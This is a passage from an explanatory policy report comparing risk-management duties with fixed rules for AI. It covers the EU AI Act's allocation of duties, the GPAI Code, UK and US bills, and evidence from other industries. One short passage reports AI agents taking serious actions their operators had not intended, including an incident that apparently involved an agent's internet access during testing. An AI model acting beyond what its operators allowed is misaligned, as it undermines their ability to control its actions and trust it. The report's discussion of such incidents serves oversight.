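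Like the maker of an X-ray tool that a hospital retrains, the software company would normally have to give the bank information and access. But Article 25 removes this duty if the software company has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one. The bank would then have all of a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to carry them out. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, similarly found that British law gives developers far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to spot or prevent harm.

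If the software company itself sells the agent for loan decisions, it is the provider from the start. Article 25 then requires it to agree in writing with its suppliers, including the model's maker, on the information and access it needs to comply with the Act. A small software company may have little power to negotiate these terms. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the information gaps between companies in the chain.

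Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, also treats companies that retrain a model for a special purpose as a separate group. Without one of these, the duties for the loan agent look like this:

| | Must know | Must test | Must report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's maker | What the model can and can't do, and pass this on to companies that build on it | Large-scale dangers, if the model is among the most capable | Serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, if the model is among the most capable |
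| Software company (provider) | The agent's purpose and foreseeable misuse | The whole agent | Serious incidents to the national authority |
| Bank (deployer) | The instructions, and how the agent could affect applicants' rights | Nothing before release, but it must monitor the agent in use | Risks and serious incidents to the provider and the authority |

The bank must assess the effect on applicants' rights before it starts using the agent, and send the result to the authority. According to Uuk, the European Commission is collecting comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

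The division of duties makes problems harder to diagnose. Suppose the maker updates the model, and the agent begins to reject applicants who have recently moved house. The bank receives the complaints and the software company has the logs, but only the maker knows what it changed. The software company should therefore insist on a contract that requires the maker to announce updates, keep the old version available for a time and answer questions about incidents.

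With 60 days' notice, the software company could test the new version properly. To detect a rise in wrong answers from 2% to 3%, it would need about 1,400 test conversations, assuming the same error rates as in the X-ray calculation. A computer could run these in a day, whereas the hospital needed 14 months to collect enough urgent scans. But the test would reveal only problems that occur in those conversations.

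### Right once or right every time?

A chatbot can answer a question correctly in a test and wrongly when a customer asks it again. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture. They grouped the questions into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and asked each of 18 models every question six times.

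The five best models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single tries. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 right answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

The second score is strict. Suppose a model answers three of a family's four questions correctly on all six tries and the fourth on five of six. That is 23 right answers out of 24, or 96%. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six answers to the fourth question, and only 5 of them leave out the wrong one. The model therefore scores 5/15, or 33%, for that family.

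If mistakes occurred at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual scores are higher because models tend to fail the same questions repeatedly. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries, and allowing it four tries raised this only to 97.9%. Rerunning a test would not expose that kind of mistake, but rewording the question might. Among the 12 best models, only one question caused trouble in most families with any failure.

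These scores don't predict how often the bank's agent will fail, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong and gave the models no tools or special instructions. People working alone without a calculator answered 91% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' score on a single try. Nobody tested them on repeats and variants, so the study can't show whether call centre staff would be more consistent than a chatbot.

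The results are more useful as advice on testing. The software company should ask each important question several times and in several wordings. If customers can send photographs of documents, it should test those separately, because errors in reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers. It should also test its product with the exact settings it will sell. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, the strict score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 97.5% to 55.1% when the researchers reduced how much it reasoned before answering. A company might make the same change to save money, and the drop could easily go unnoticed in a short demonstration.

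Consistency matters even more for agents, because one early mistake can spoil every later step. If an agent needs 20 steps to settle a complaint and gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task correctly only 82% of the time. The software company can raise that rate by adding checks between steps, such as asking the customer to confirm the amount before the agent makes a refund.

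### Who manages risk inside the model's maker?

The software company can't do much about dangers that come from the model itself, so the EU regulates the model's maker separately. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how makers can meet their duties. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, divide the Code into two tiers. All makers have basic duties on transparency and copyright. Makers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", also have duties on safety and security. More than two dozen companies had signed the Code by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

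The Code's Commitment 8 covers who at the company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from October, explains how to interpret it. The company must assign four responsibilities, which it might do like this:

| Responsibility | Who might hold it | What they might do before a release |
|---|---|---|
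| Risk oversight | A committee of the board | Ask why the safety tests took only a week |
| Risk ownership | The head of research | Decide how to reduce the dangers the tests found |
| Risk support and monitoring | A chief risk officer | Track all the risks and challenge the head of research |
| Risk assurance | Internal or outside auditors | Check whether the other three are doing their jobs |

British bank rules instead put one senior manager in overall charge of model risk, but four separate roles make it harder for anyone to approve their own work. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power is easy to overlook, but a safety team that has to wait for spare computers may not finish its tests before the launch.

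*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses companies' own safety policies, uses similar criteria, including a risk officer, internal audit and a board committee. Such criteria show whether a company has people in place to manage risk, but not whether they will stop a profitable release. Commitment 8 also does little for the bank directly, since wrong advice about overdrafts is not a systemic risk. The bank benefits more from the transparency chapter, which covers what makers must tell companies that build on their models.

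A company that follows the Code gets no presumption of conformity, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) points out. Mishcon de Reya reproduces the relevant part of the Act's preamble, which lets makers rely on codes "to demonstrate compliance" but reserves the presumption for suitable published harmonised standards. Companies can therefore use the Code to show compliance until a standard exists. If the Commission thinks a signatory's tests are too weak, the company can use the Code as evidence in its favour, but the Commission doesn't have to overcome a legal presumption.

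This makes sense for a document about methods that are still changing, because it leaves the Commission free to ask for more. But much then depends on how closely the Commission checks. Uuk reports that it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. In November, several civil society groups called on EU leaders to enforce the rules fully, if necessary by fining companies or removing models from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what model makers declare about their own tests.

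Voluntary reporting is no substitute for this. *Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) analyses 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September 2026 under a scheme the OECD runs for the G7. The scheme's tick-box questions make companies easier to compare, which could help a software company choose a model. But the companies write the reports themselves, and those with the most to hide can decline to take part.

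### Broad principles or required plans?

Coglianese and Crum consider management-based regulation arguably the only strategy that can cope with the many uses of general-purpose models, since no regulator could foresee them all. Performance standards can work for a narrow task, such as checking legal citations, but not for everything a general-purpose model might do. Under liability rules, a court may struggle to decide whether the model's maker, the software company or the user caused the harm.

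Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From principles to rules*, suggest that the law should first bind developers of the most advanced models to broad principles, such as that AI systems should be safe and secure, while regulators closely watch how developers apply them. As regulators learned which precautions work, they would probably add more specific rules, such as a fixed procedure for testing dangerous capabilities. Schuett and colleagues argue that detailed rules written too early would soon be out of date and would encourage box-ticking. However, broad principles give companies less certainty and are more expensive to enforce.

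Coglianese and Crum are less convinced by binding principles. They write that a principle nobody can measure works much like liability, because a company may learn only afterwards that it has broken the law. The software company can't tell from "The agent must be safe" whether 1,400 test conversations are enough. Close supervision would reduce the problem, since the regulator could object before release. But it would then be reading plans and test results, much as it would under management-based regulation.

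The two proposals are therefore more similar than they seem, and both need a regulator with expert staff. Coglianese and Crum warn that companies may relax their efforts when regulators stop paying attention. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes a flexible, principles-based regulator for Britain to oversee the most advanced AI development.

Adding specific rules later is a good idea, and the incidents of 2026 suggest where to start. In September, Britain's AI minister told Parliament that agents had taken serious actions their operators had not intended (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had all reported such cases. When the same kind of failure happens at several organisations, a regulator may know enough to write a rule. For example, it could require two people to approve any internet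 connection for an agent under test. The institute's incident shows that expertise alone doesn't prevent these failures.

### Britain's undefined limits

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. It lists ten gaps in Britain's rules for AI safety. The first is that nobody has defined which harms are acceptable or set thresholds for risk. Others include the lack of powers to examine models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, a duty to report incidents and a power to stop a release. The AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation.

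The committee thinks the government, which answers to Parliament, must ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable. Nothing like HSE's limits on the risk of death exists for an AI system that escapes its operator's control. The other powers depend on such limits. For example, an inspector who finds that a model helps users with 3 of 100 attempted cyberattacks can't say whether it has failed unless someone has set a limit.

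The committee also argues that no single approach is enough, and suggests that Britain may need five together: specific laws for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The general duty would resemble the one British employers have had since 1974, and would also leave companies and courts to decide how much precaution is enough.

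The government has not yet answered each recommendation. Its nearest response came on 30 November, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles to MPs: human control of AI at every level, openness about risks with rapid reporting of incidents, independent experts who check developers' risk management, and AI that serves the public good. The committee's chairman, who welcomed the principles, includes the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham also quoted a letter in which the AI Security Institute (2026) warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though the institute called this highly uncertain.

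None of the four principles sets a threshold, and Burnham presented them as the start of an international conversation. Six days later the business secretary rejected a British law that would require independent tests of the most advanced models. The two positions are compatible if the government hopes for an international agreement or for voluntary checks inside the companies. Until either is in place, a developer can still refuse an independent check. In a letter to the committee in September, Narayan (2026) had written that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

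### American bills to block models

Members of the US Congress have proposed bills that go further, though none was law by early December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. Anthropic drafted a fourth proposal, which was confidential until Politico published it in October. The Next Web describes it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

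| Proposal | Distinctive feature | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A power to block models without detailed federal standards | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | A slow regulator could delay safe models too |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside AI companies | Most measures would take 18 months to start |
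| Anthropic's draft | The government must show a court that a catastrophe is imminent | By then it may be too late to act |

The most important difference is who has to act first. Under the MONITOR Act, a model would stay off the market until the government approved it, so the developer would have a strong reason to supply good evidence. Where the government must act to block a model, a shortage of staff or evidence helps the developer. Anthropic's draft would make blocking hardest, but it would give developers the most protection against a mistaken or political decision. It would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

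The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Evaluators inside the companies would have access that outside auditors often lack, but they would need safeguards against becoming too close to the people they check, such as moving to a different company every year or two.

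Blocking a model before release costs its developer money, but blocking one already in use could also disrupt thousands of applications. If the bank's agent depended on that model, customers might be unable to freeze a stolen card. The software company should therefore test a second model in advance, and the bank should keep enough staff to handle urgent calls without the agent.

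## Does risk management protect people better than fixed rules?

Risk management protects people better than fixed rules when the dangers differ between companies and a regulator can't easily measure the result. Fixed rules, which here include prescriptive rules and performance standards, work better when the danger is well known and one remedy or test suits every company. The best evidence comes from American pollution law, where planning duties reduced factories' toxic emissions by about 30%, although the plants showed no clear improvement after six years. The evidence for AI is much more limited.

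### What companies know and regulators don't

Supporters of required management start from the fact that companies know their own products better than any inspector does. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, compare required management with prescriptive rules and performance standards. If research and inspection cost nothing, all three would work equally well, because a government could write a perfect rule for every factory. In reality, the choice depends on how much companies differ and how easily the regulator can measure what they do to the public:

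| | Companies are alike and change slowly | Companies differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are easy to measure** | Prescriptive rule or performance standard | Performance standard |
| **Results are hard to measure** | Prescriptive rule | Required management |

A fixed rule can fail to prevent the harm it was written to address. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race in a model, which can still learn to discriminate from postcodes. Suppose a lender deletes race from its data, and its model then refuses 30% of applicants from mostly Black districts and 15% of applicants from elsewhere, although both groups repay equally often. The lender has obeyed the rule, and if the rule also stops it from recording race for testing, it may never discover the problem. A duty to look for discrimination would cover postcodes even if legislators hadn't thought of them.

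Critics can reply that a company may know about a danger and prefer to leave it alone. Coglianese and Lazer accept that companies' interests only partly overlap with the public's, but they point out that companies often haven't looked for a problem because looking costs money. Suppose searching for unfair refusals would cost the lender £50,000, and correcting them would bring it £30,000 in extra profit and its applicants £200,000 in benefits. The lender won't search voluntarily. If the law makes it pay for the search anyway, it will probably correct the refusals, because doing so would add £30,000 to its profits. If the correction would reduce its profits, however, the law would also have to require the lender to act on what it found.

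Fixed rules also become outdated. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* warns that a prescriptive rule can block a better technology. A performance standard gives companies more choice of technology, but a very strict one may leave them almost none. In 2007, the United States cut an exhaust limit by nearly 90%, and most engine makers had to fit catalytic converters because no other available technology could meet it. They were still free to switch if a better technology appeared later.

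A regulator can soften a prescriptive rule by letting companies use any other method that they show to be equally safe. This answers much of the objection that fixed rules hold back innovation, but someone has to judge each alternative. If hundreds of AI developers applied for exceptions, the regulator would need almost as many experts as it would need to review risk management plans.

### When is a fixed rule cheaper?

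The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the costs of rules and standards in a 1992 article. By a "standard" he meant a general requirement, such as "drive safely", whose exact meaning an official or a court decides afterwards, not a technical standard like those for the AI Act. The exact meaning of a rule is decided in advance, so it costs more to write because someone has to do the research first, but it costs less each time a person needs to know what the law requires. Rules therefore make most sense for situations that come up often.

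Suppose a regulator spends £1 million working out how many urgent scans an X-ray tool may miss, and each company then spends £10,000 showing that its tool meets the limit. A general requirement to keep the risk "acceptable" would cost £100,000 to write, but each company would spend £60,000 choosing and defending its own limit. The fixed limit costs £900,000 more to write but saves each company £50,000, so it is cheaper overall if more than 18 companies sell such tools. If technical progress forces the regulator to repeat the study after three years, the new study recovers its £1 million cost only if at least 20 companies use the result.

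The comparison favours fixed rules for common products and general requirements for unusual ones. AI is a difficult case because thousands of companies may use it, but a fixed rule saves money only among those whose systems are similar enough to share it.

Management-based regulation is partly a rule and partly a standard in Kaplow's sense. The AI Act, for example, fixes the steps of risk management but leaves the meaning of "acceptable" open. A regulator could reduce the cost by setting limits for the most common products and leaving companies with other products to justify their own limits.

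Small companies often prefer fixed rules. When the American pipeline regulator extended its risk management requirements to local gas networks, many of the hundreds of small utilities affected complained that they had too few engineers to write and run such programmes. They wanted to know exactly what to do. The regulator helped to develop SHRIMP, a computer program that guides small operators through writing a plan. A similar program could help an AI company with five employees, but it might also encourage the company to fill in the boxes without thinking about its own product.

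### Compliance on paper

The most common objection to required risk management is that companies will write plans and ignore them. Some people in the offshore oil industry call this "pencil-whipping".

The way a regulator checks can make this worse. State inspectors of American gas networks use an 11-page form with about 50 questions, mostly yes-or-no. One is whether the written procedures contain a method for ranking threats, so a company with a bad method could truthfully get a "yes". For large transmission pipelines, federal inspectors have a 132-page manual with instructions to examine records, interview staff and check whether the company updated its assessment when conditions changed. The National Academies think the regulator chose the short form partly because many states lack the staff for anything more demanding.

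British and Norwegian offshore regulators go further by sending experts to meet workers and managers on site and check whether they follow the plan. This answers the paperwork objection well, but it is expensive, because an inspector needs days to judge whether managers take a risk assessment seriously and only a minute to see whether a required valve is in place.

Heavier fines aren't a complete solution, because a company that faces severe punishment for missing its own targets has a reason to set easy ones. Suppose the maker of an X-ray tool could aim to miss at most 2 urgent scans a year and expects to meet that target in most years. If every failure brings a large fine, the company is less likely to be fined if it writes 5 in its plan instead. A regulator can prevent this by setting a minimum standard that applies whatever the company writes in its plan.

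Companies also avoid planning duties altogether. A 1998 study of American chemical safety plans found that some smaller companies moved chemicals off site, which put the companies below the legal threshold. Some then kept the chemicals in unsafe conditions, so the law increased the risk. The threshold caused this problem, and a fixed rule that applied only above a certain quantity would have the same weakness.

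### Harms that are hard to count, and people who can't complain

Margot Kaminski, another legal scholar, argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that risk regulation gives more attention to harms that people can measure. A hospital can count missed scans, but it can't as easily measure the humiliation of a patient whom a machine wrongly labels a drug addict. She also argues that risk management tends to assume a company will use the technology and only needs to fix it, so the company may never seriously ask whether it should use the system at all.

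Both are good reasons to be careful, but performance standards favour measurable harms even more than risk management does, because they require a measurement. The National Academies compare regulators who focus on what they can measure to a drunk who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is there. A risk management plan can at least describe a harm in words. Bans are better suited to settling whether a system should be used at all, and legislators can combine them with risk management, as they did in the AI Act.

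Kaminski's objection about individuals is stronger. Risk management tries to reduce harm across a population and does little by itself for a particular victim. Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 2 of every 1,000 qualified applicants, and the provider has good reasons for accepting that risk. A rejected applicant may have lost a job she needed, and the provider's risk management file doesn't give her a way to challenge the decision.

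The AI Act lets anyone with grounds to think that a company has broken it complain to a market surveillance authority, and gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. But a complaint may not lead to compensation, and someone who doesn't know that a program rejected her is unlikely to complain. Fixed rules don't automatically solve these problems either. A rule on how to test hiring software helps a rejected applicant only if she can find out about a breach and somebody can enforce the rule on her behalf.

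Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to help. The North Sea safety cases are not public, and Massachusetts treats companies' plans for reducing toxic chemicals as trade secrets. Companies have a fair reason to hide a formula but less reason to hide how often their products harm people. Publishing test results and incident figures would help victims, journalists and researchers without requiring companies to reveal their code.

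### Pollution plans cut emissions, at least at first

In the 1990s, 14 American states began to require factories to plan how they would reduce pollution from toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) uses data on just over 31,000 factories to compare changes in pollution in those states with changes elsewhere. This is better than comparing one state before and after its law, because factories across the country might have been getting cleaner anyway.

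Plants with a planning duty reduced their emissions to about 30% below those of similar plants in other states. They were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, by changing how they made things.

The result is surprising because the duties could be weak. In Massachusetts, a planner authorised by the state had to certify each plan, but the company didn't have to carry it out. Coglianese and Lazer suggest a likely explanation, which is that once companies had to look for changes, they found some that also saved them money.

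The National Academies knew of no other study that supported a causal link between required management and better results. It still has several weaknesses:

- **The states chose their own laws.** A state that cares about pollution might pass a planning law and also inspect factories more often. Comparing changes over time removes lasting differences between states, but not the effect of other measures introduced in the same years.
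- **The factories reported their own emissions.** *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper from Brandeis University, points out that closer monitoring could raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them.
- **Small users don't have to report.** Suppose a factory must report a chemical if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. It cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900, and its releases fall from 1,000 pounds to about 940. The official figure drops from 1,000 to zero. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, later used data from Massachusetts to study how such thresholds can distort conclusions.
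- **Weight is a rough measure of danger.** A factory that replaces 1,000 pounds of a mild poison with 500 pounds of a much stronger one looks cleaner.

*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, also from Brandeis, suggests a smaller effect. It followed nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and found that state pollution-prevention programmes reduced toxic releases by 11% to 15%. The two studies used different samples, so the lower figure doesn't refute the higher one. Taken together, they suggest that such programmes probably helped, but the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

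Bennear's study also found that improvements at plants in states with planning laws were no longer statistically significant after six years. Managers may have made the cheap changes first and then treated the plan as paperwork, plants in other states may have caught up, or the data may have been too noisy to show a small continuing effect. Each explanation calls for a different response, so a government that copied these laws should keep measuring emissions for at least ten years.

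Fixed rules don't always work either. After 1990, the US Environmental Protection Agency set standards for toxic air pollution based on the control technology available to each industry. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* estimates that the standards led to little or no extra reduction at oil refineries, drug makers and wood furniture factories. This doesn't show that planning duties are better, because the two kinds of law covered different plants, pollutants and years. A fair test would give similar plants a planning duty in one place and a fixed rule in another.

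### Explosions, oil rigs and fruit juice

Figures from other industries also suggest that risk management reduces harm, but they are weaker evidence. In 1984, a leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. American regulators responded by requiring chemical plants to work out what could go wrong, write operating procedures and have an audit every three years. In roughly the ten years after the rule, insurance claims for damage at major plants fell by 40%. But nobody compared these plants with similar ones outside the rule, and better equipment or a few lucky years could explain some of the fall.

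Norway's offshore regulator calculated that the risk of a major accident had fallen by about half in a decade. It based this estimate on warning signs such as gas leaks and small fires, because major accidents were too rare to count. The method is reasonable, but it works only if fewer small incidents mean fewer major accidents. Even if the risk did halve, the requirement to manage risk may not have been the cause.

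Food safety is a good candidate for hazard planning because inspectors can't see bacteria. American meat inspectors used to rely on looking at carcasses and smelling them, a method called "poke and sniff". In 1996, the Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry plants to plan their own controls against contamination, and the Food and Drug Administration later introduced similar duties for juice. Coglianese and Crum cite Travis Minor and Matt Parrett's 2017 study of the juice rule as evidence that such duties reduce illness.

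But the juice rule also contains a performance standard. Producers must treat juice to reduce the most resistant dangerous microbe by a factor of 100,000, which would leave 10 bacteria out of a million. If fewer people became ill, the cause could be the planning, the required result, or both. The study therefore supports combining the two designs more than planning alone. Cases of food poisoning are also hard to count, because most people who get sick from juice never find out what caused it.

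### A safety case that missed a fatal fault

In September 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The official inquiry, Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. The safety case that BAE Systems had prepared for the aircraft a few years earlier should have revealed the danger.

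According to the review, almost everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and didn't make this clear to the Ministry of Defence. Neither the ministry's own team nor QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, checked the work properly. Haddon-Cave wanted much shorter documents, called "risk cases", that concentrated on the main dangers.

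The review shows that a safety case can give false confidence even when the law or the customer requires outside advice. It can't show how often this happens, because such inquiries only follow crashes. A simple requirement to check every place where fuel could touch a hot surface might have been a more reliable way to find the fault. Fixed rules work well for dangers that engineers already understand, as they did this one.

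An AI company should list the hazards it hasn't yet assessed, rather than argue that a model must be safe because customers have used it for years. An outsider should see that list before approving the model. A reviewer who learns that 40% of the hazards are still unassessed can ask why the company wants to release the model, even without understanding the software.

### Boeing's employees checked Boeing's aircraft

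Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf.

The US House of Representatives' transport committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the software and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within 4 seconds. Several of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test but didn't report it to the agency.

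Aircraft must also meet many detailed rules, so this was not simply a failure of management-based regulation. Boeing's employees were checking compliance with those rules, and the analysis depended on the company's assumption about pilots. Any form of regulation can fail in this way if the company controls the evidence. Delegation has a better overall record than the two crashes suggest. The FAA had used it for decades, during which flying became much safer, and the agency could not employ enough engineers to check every part itself.

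Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020, for example by giving the FAA a say over which employees may act on the agency's behalf. The AI Act's internal check gives providers even more freedom, since no one acting for a public authority has to look at most high-risk systems before they are sold. A provider's employees may get a result like that of the 10-second test and face the same pressure not to mention it, so they need a protected way to tell the regulator directly.

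### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City has one of the few AI laws that researchers have studied in use. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly independent bias audit, publish a summary of it and notify applicants. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30/40, or 0.75.

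This law requires audits and disclosure but not risk management. The employer doesn't have to look for other hazards, such as the tool rejecting disabled applicants, or monitor what happens between audits. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although it might face a separate discrimination claim.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants. They couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because some may not have used an automated hiring tool and others may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. The city's rules cover only tools that largely determine the decision, so an employer can avoid the audit by saying that its managers make up their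 own minds, and outsiders can't easily check whether that's true.

New York's state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The city had received two complaints in about two years. A system that relies on complaints is unlikely to work when applicants don't know which software rejected them.

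The law shows that companies will often use the freedom to decide whether a duty applies to them. Too few employers published a bias audit to conclude that audits are useless, and the law doesn't show that a full risk management duty would have worked better. A clearer rule might have helped more. For example, the city could require every large employer, including those that believe they are exempt, to state publicly whether it uses software to rank applicants. Compliance would be easy to check, and the statements would give the city a list of companies to inspect.

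There is even less evidence on AI risk management duties. Nobody can yet measure the effect of the AI Act's high-risk duties, because the first begin in December 2027. The link between missing clinical tests and recalls of medical AI is evidence about the value of testing, but it doesn't show what happens when a law requires a company to manage its risks. Until researchers can compare similar AI systems with and without such a duty, the case for it rests on theory and on evidence from other industries.

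### Choosing and combining the designs

Pipelines show how a regulator can use several designs for one product. A steel pipe can corrode, burst under pressure or break when someone digs in the wrong place. American regulators treat these dangers differently, and an AI regulator could do the same for X-ray software:

| Condition | Suitable design | Pipeline | X-ray software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cause is well known and one remedy works almost everywhere | Prescriptive rule | Apply a weak electric current that prevents corrosion | Alert staff whenever the software stops sorting |
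| The regulator can measure the result, and companies can reach it in different ways | Performance standard | Stay below a maximum pressure set by a formula | Flag a minimum share of urgent scans in a secret test |
| The dangers differ between places or affect each other | Required management | Plan how to protect each stretch of pipe from digging | Plan for each hospital's scanners, staff and patients |
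| Harm occurs despite the other measures | Liability | Pay for the damage from a spill | Compensate injured patients |

To protect their pipes from digging, pipeline companies must follow both a fixed rule and a plan. The rule guarantees a minimum by requiring every operator to take part in a system that lets people call before they dig. In its plan, each operator must also decide what else its own pipes need given local conditions, such as patrols near farmland or stronger casing near houses.

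The right mix also depends on how many staff the regulator has. The American offshore regulator's roughly 125 inspectors make more than 20,000 inspections a year, or at least 160 each. They can do this because they mostly work through standard checklists. Canada's pipeline regulator, by contrast, reported that auditing one company's management system can take nearly a year. A small AI authority that required detailed plans from every company could not read most of them. It should use fixed rules for common dangers and save thorough reviews for the systems that could do the most harm.

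A regulator could also adjust its reviews to a company's record. Coglianese and Crum suggest closer monitoring, more disclosure or regulatory approval when a type of system has already caused problems. An X-ray company with a good record might only have to keep its plan on file. After a serious failure that it should have prevented, it would need approval before its next release.

The fading effect in Bennear's study is a reason to change the mix of risk management and fixed rules over time. If most companies identify the same danger in their plans and the same remedy works for nearly all of them, the regulator can turn that remedy into a fixed rule. Suppose 40 of 50 makers of X-ray software find that unfamiliar scanners cause missed emergencies, and that a warning to staff prevents most of the harm. The regulator could require the warning from all 50. The other ten would have to add it,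 and the 40 would have to keep it even after inspectors stopped asking about it.
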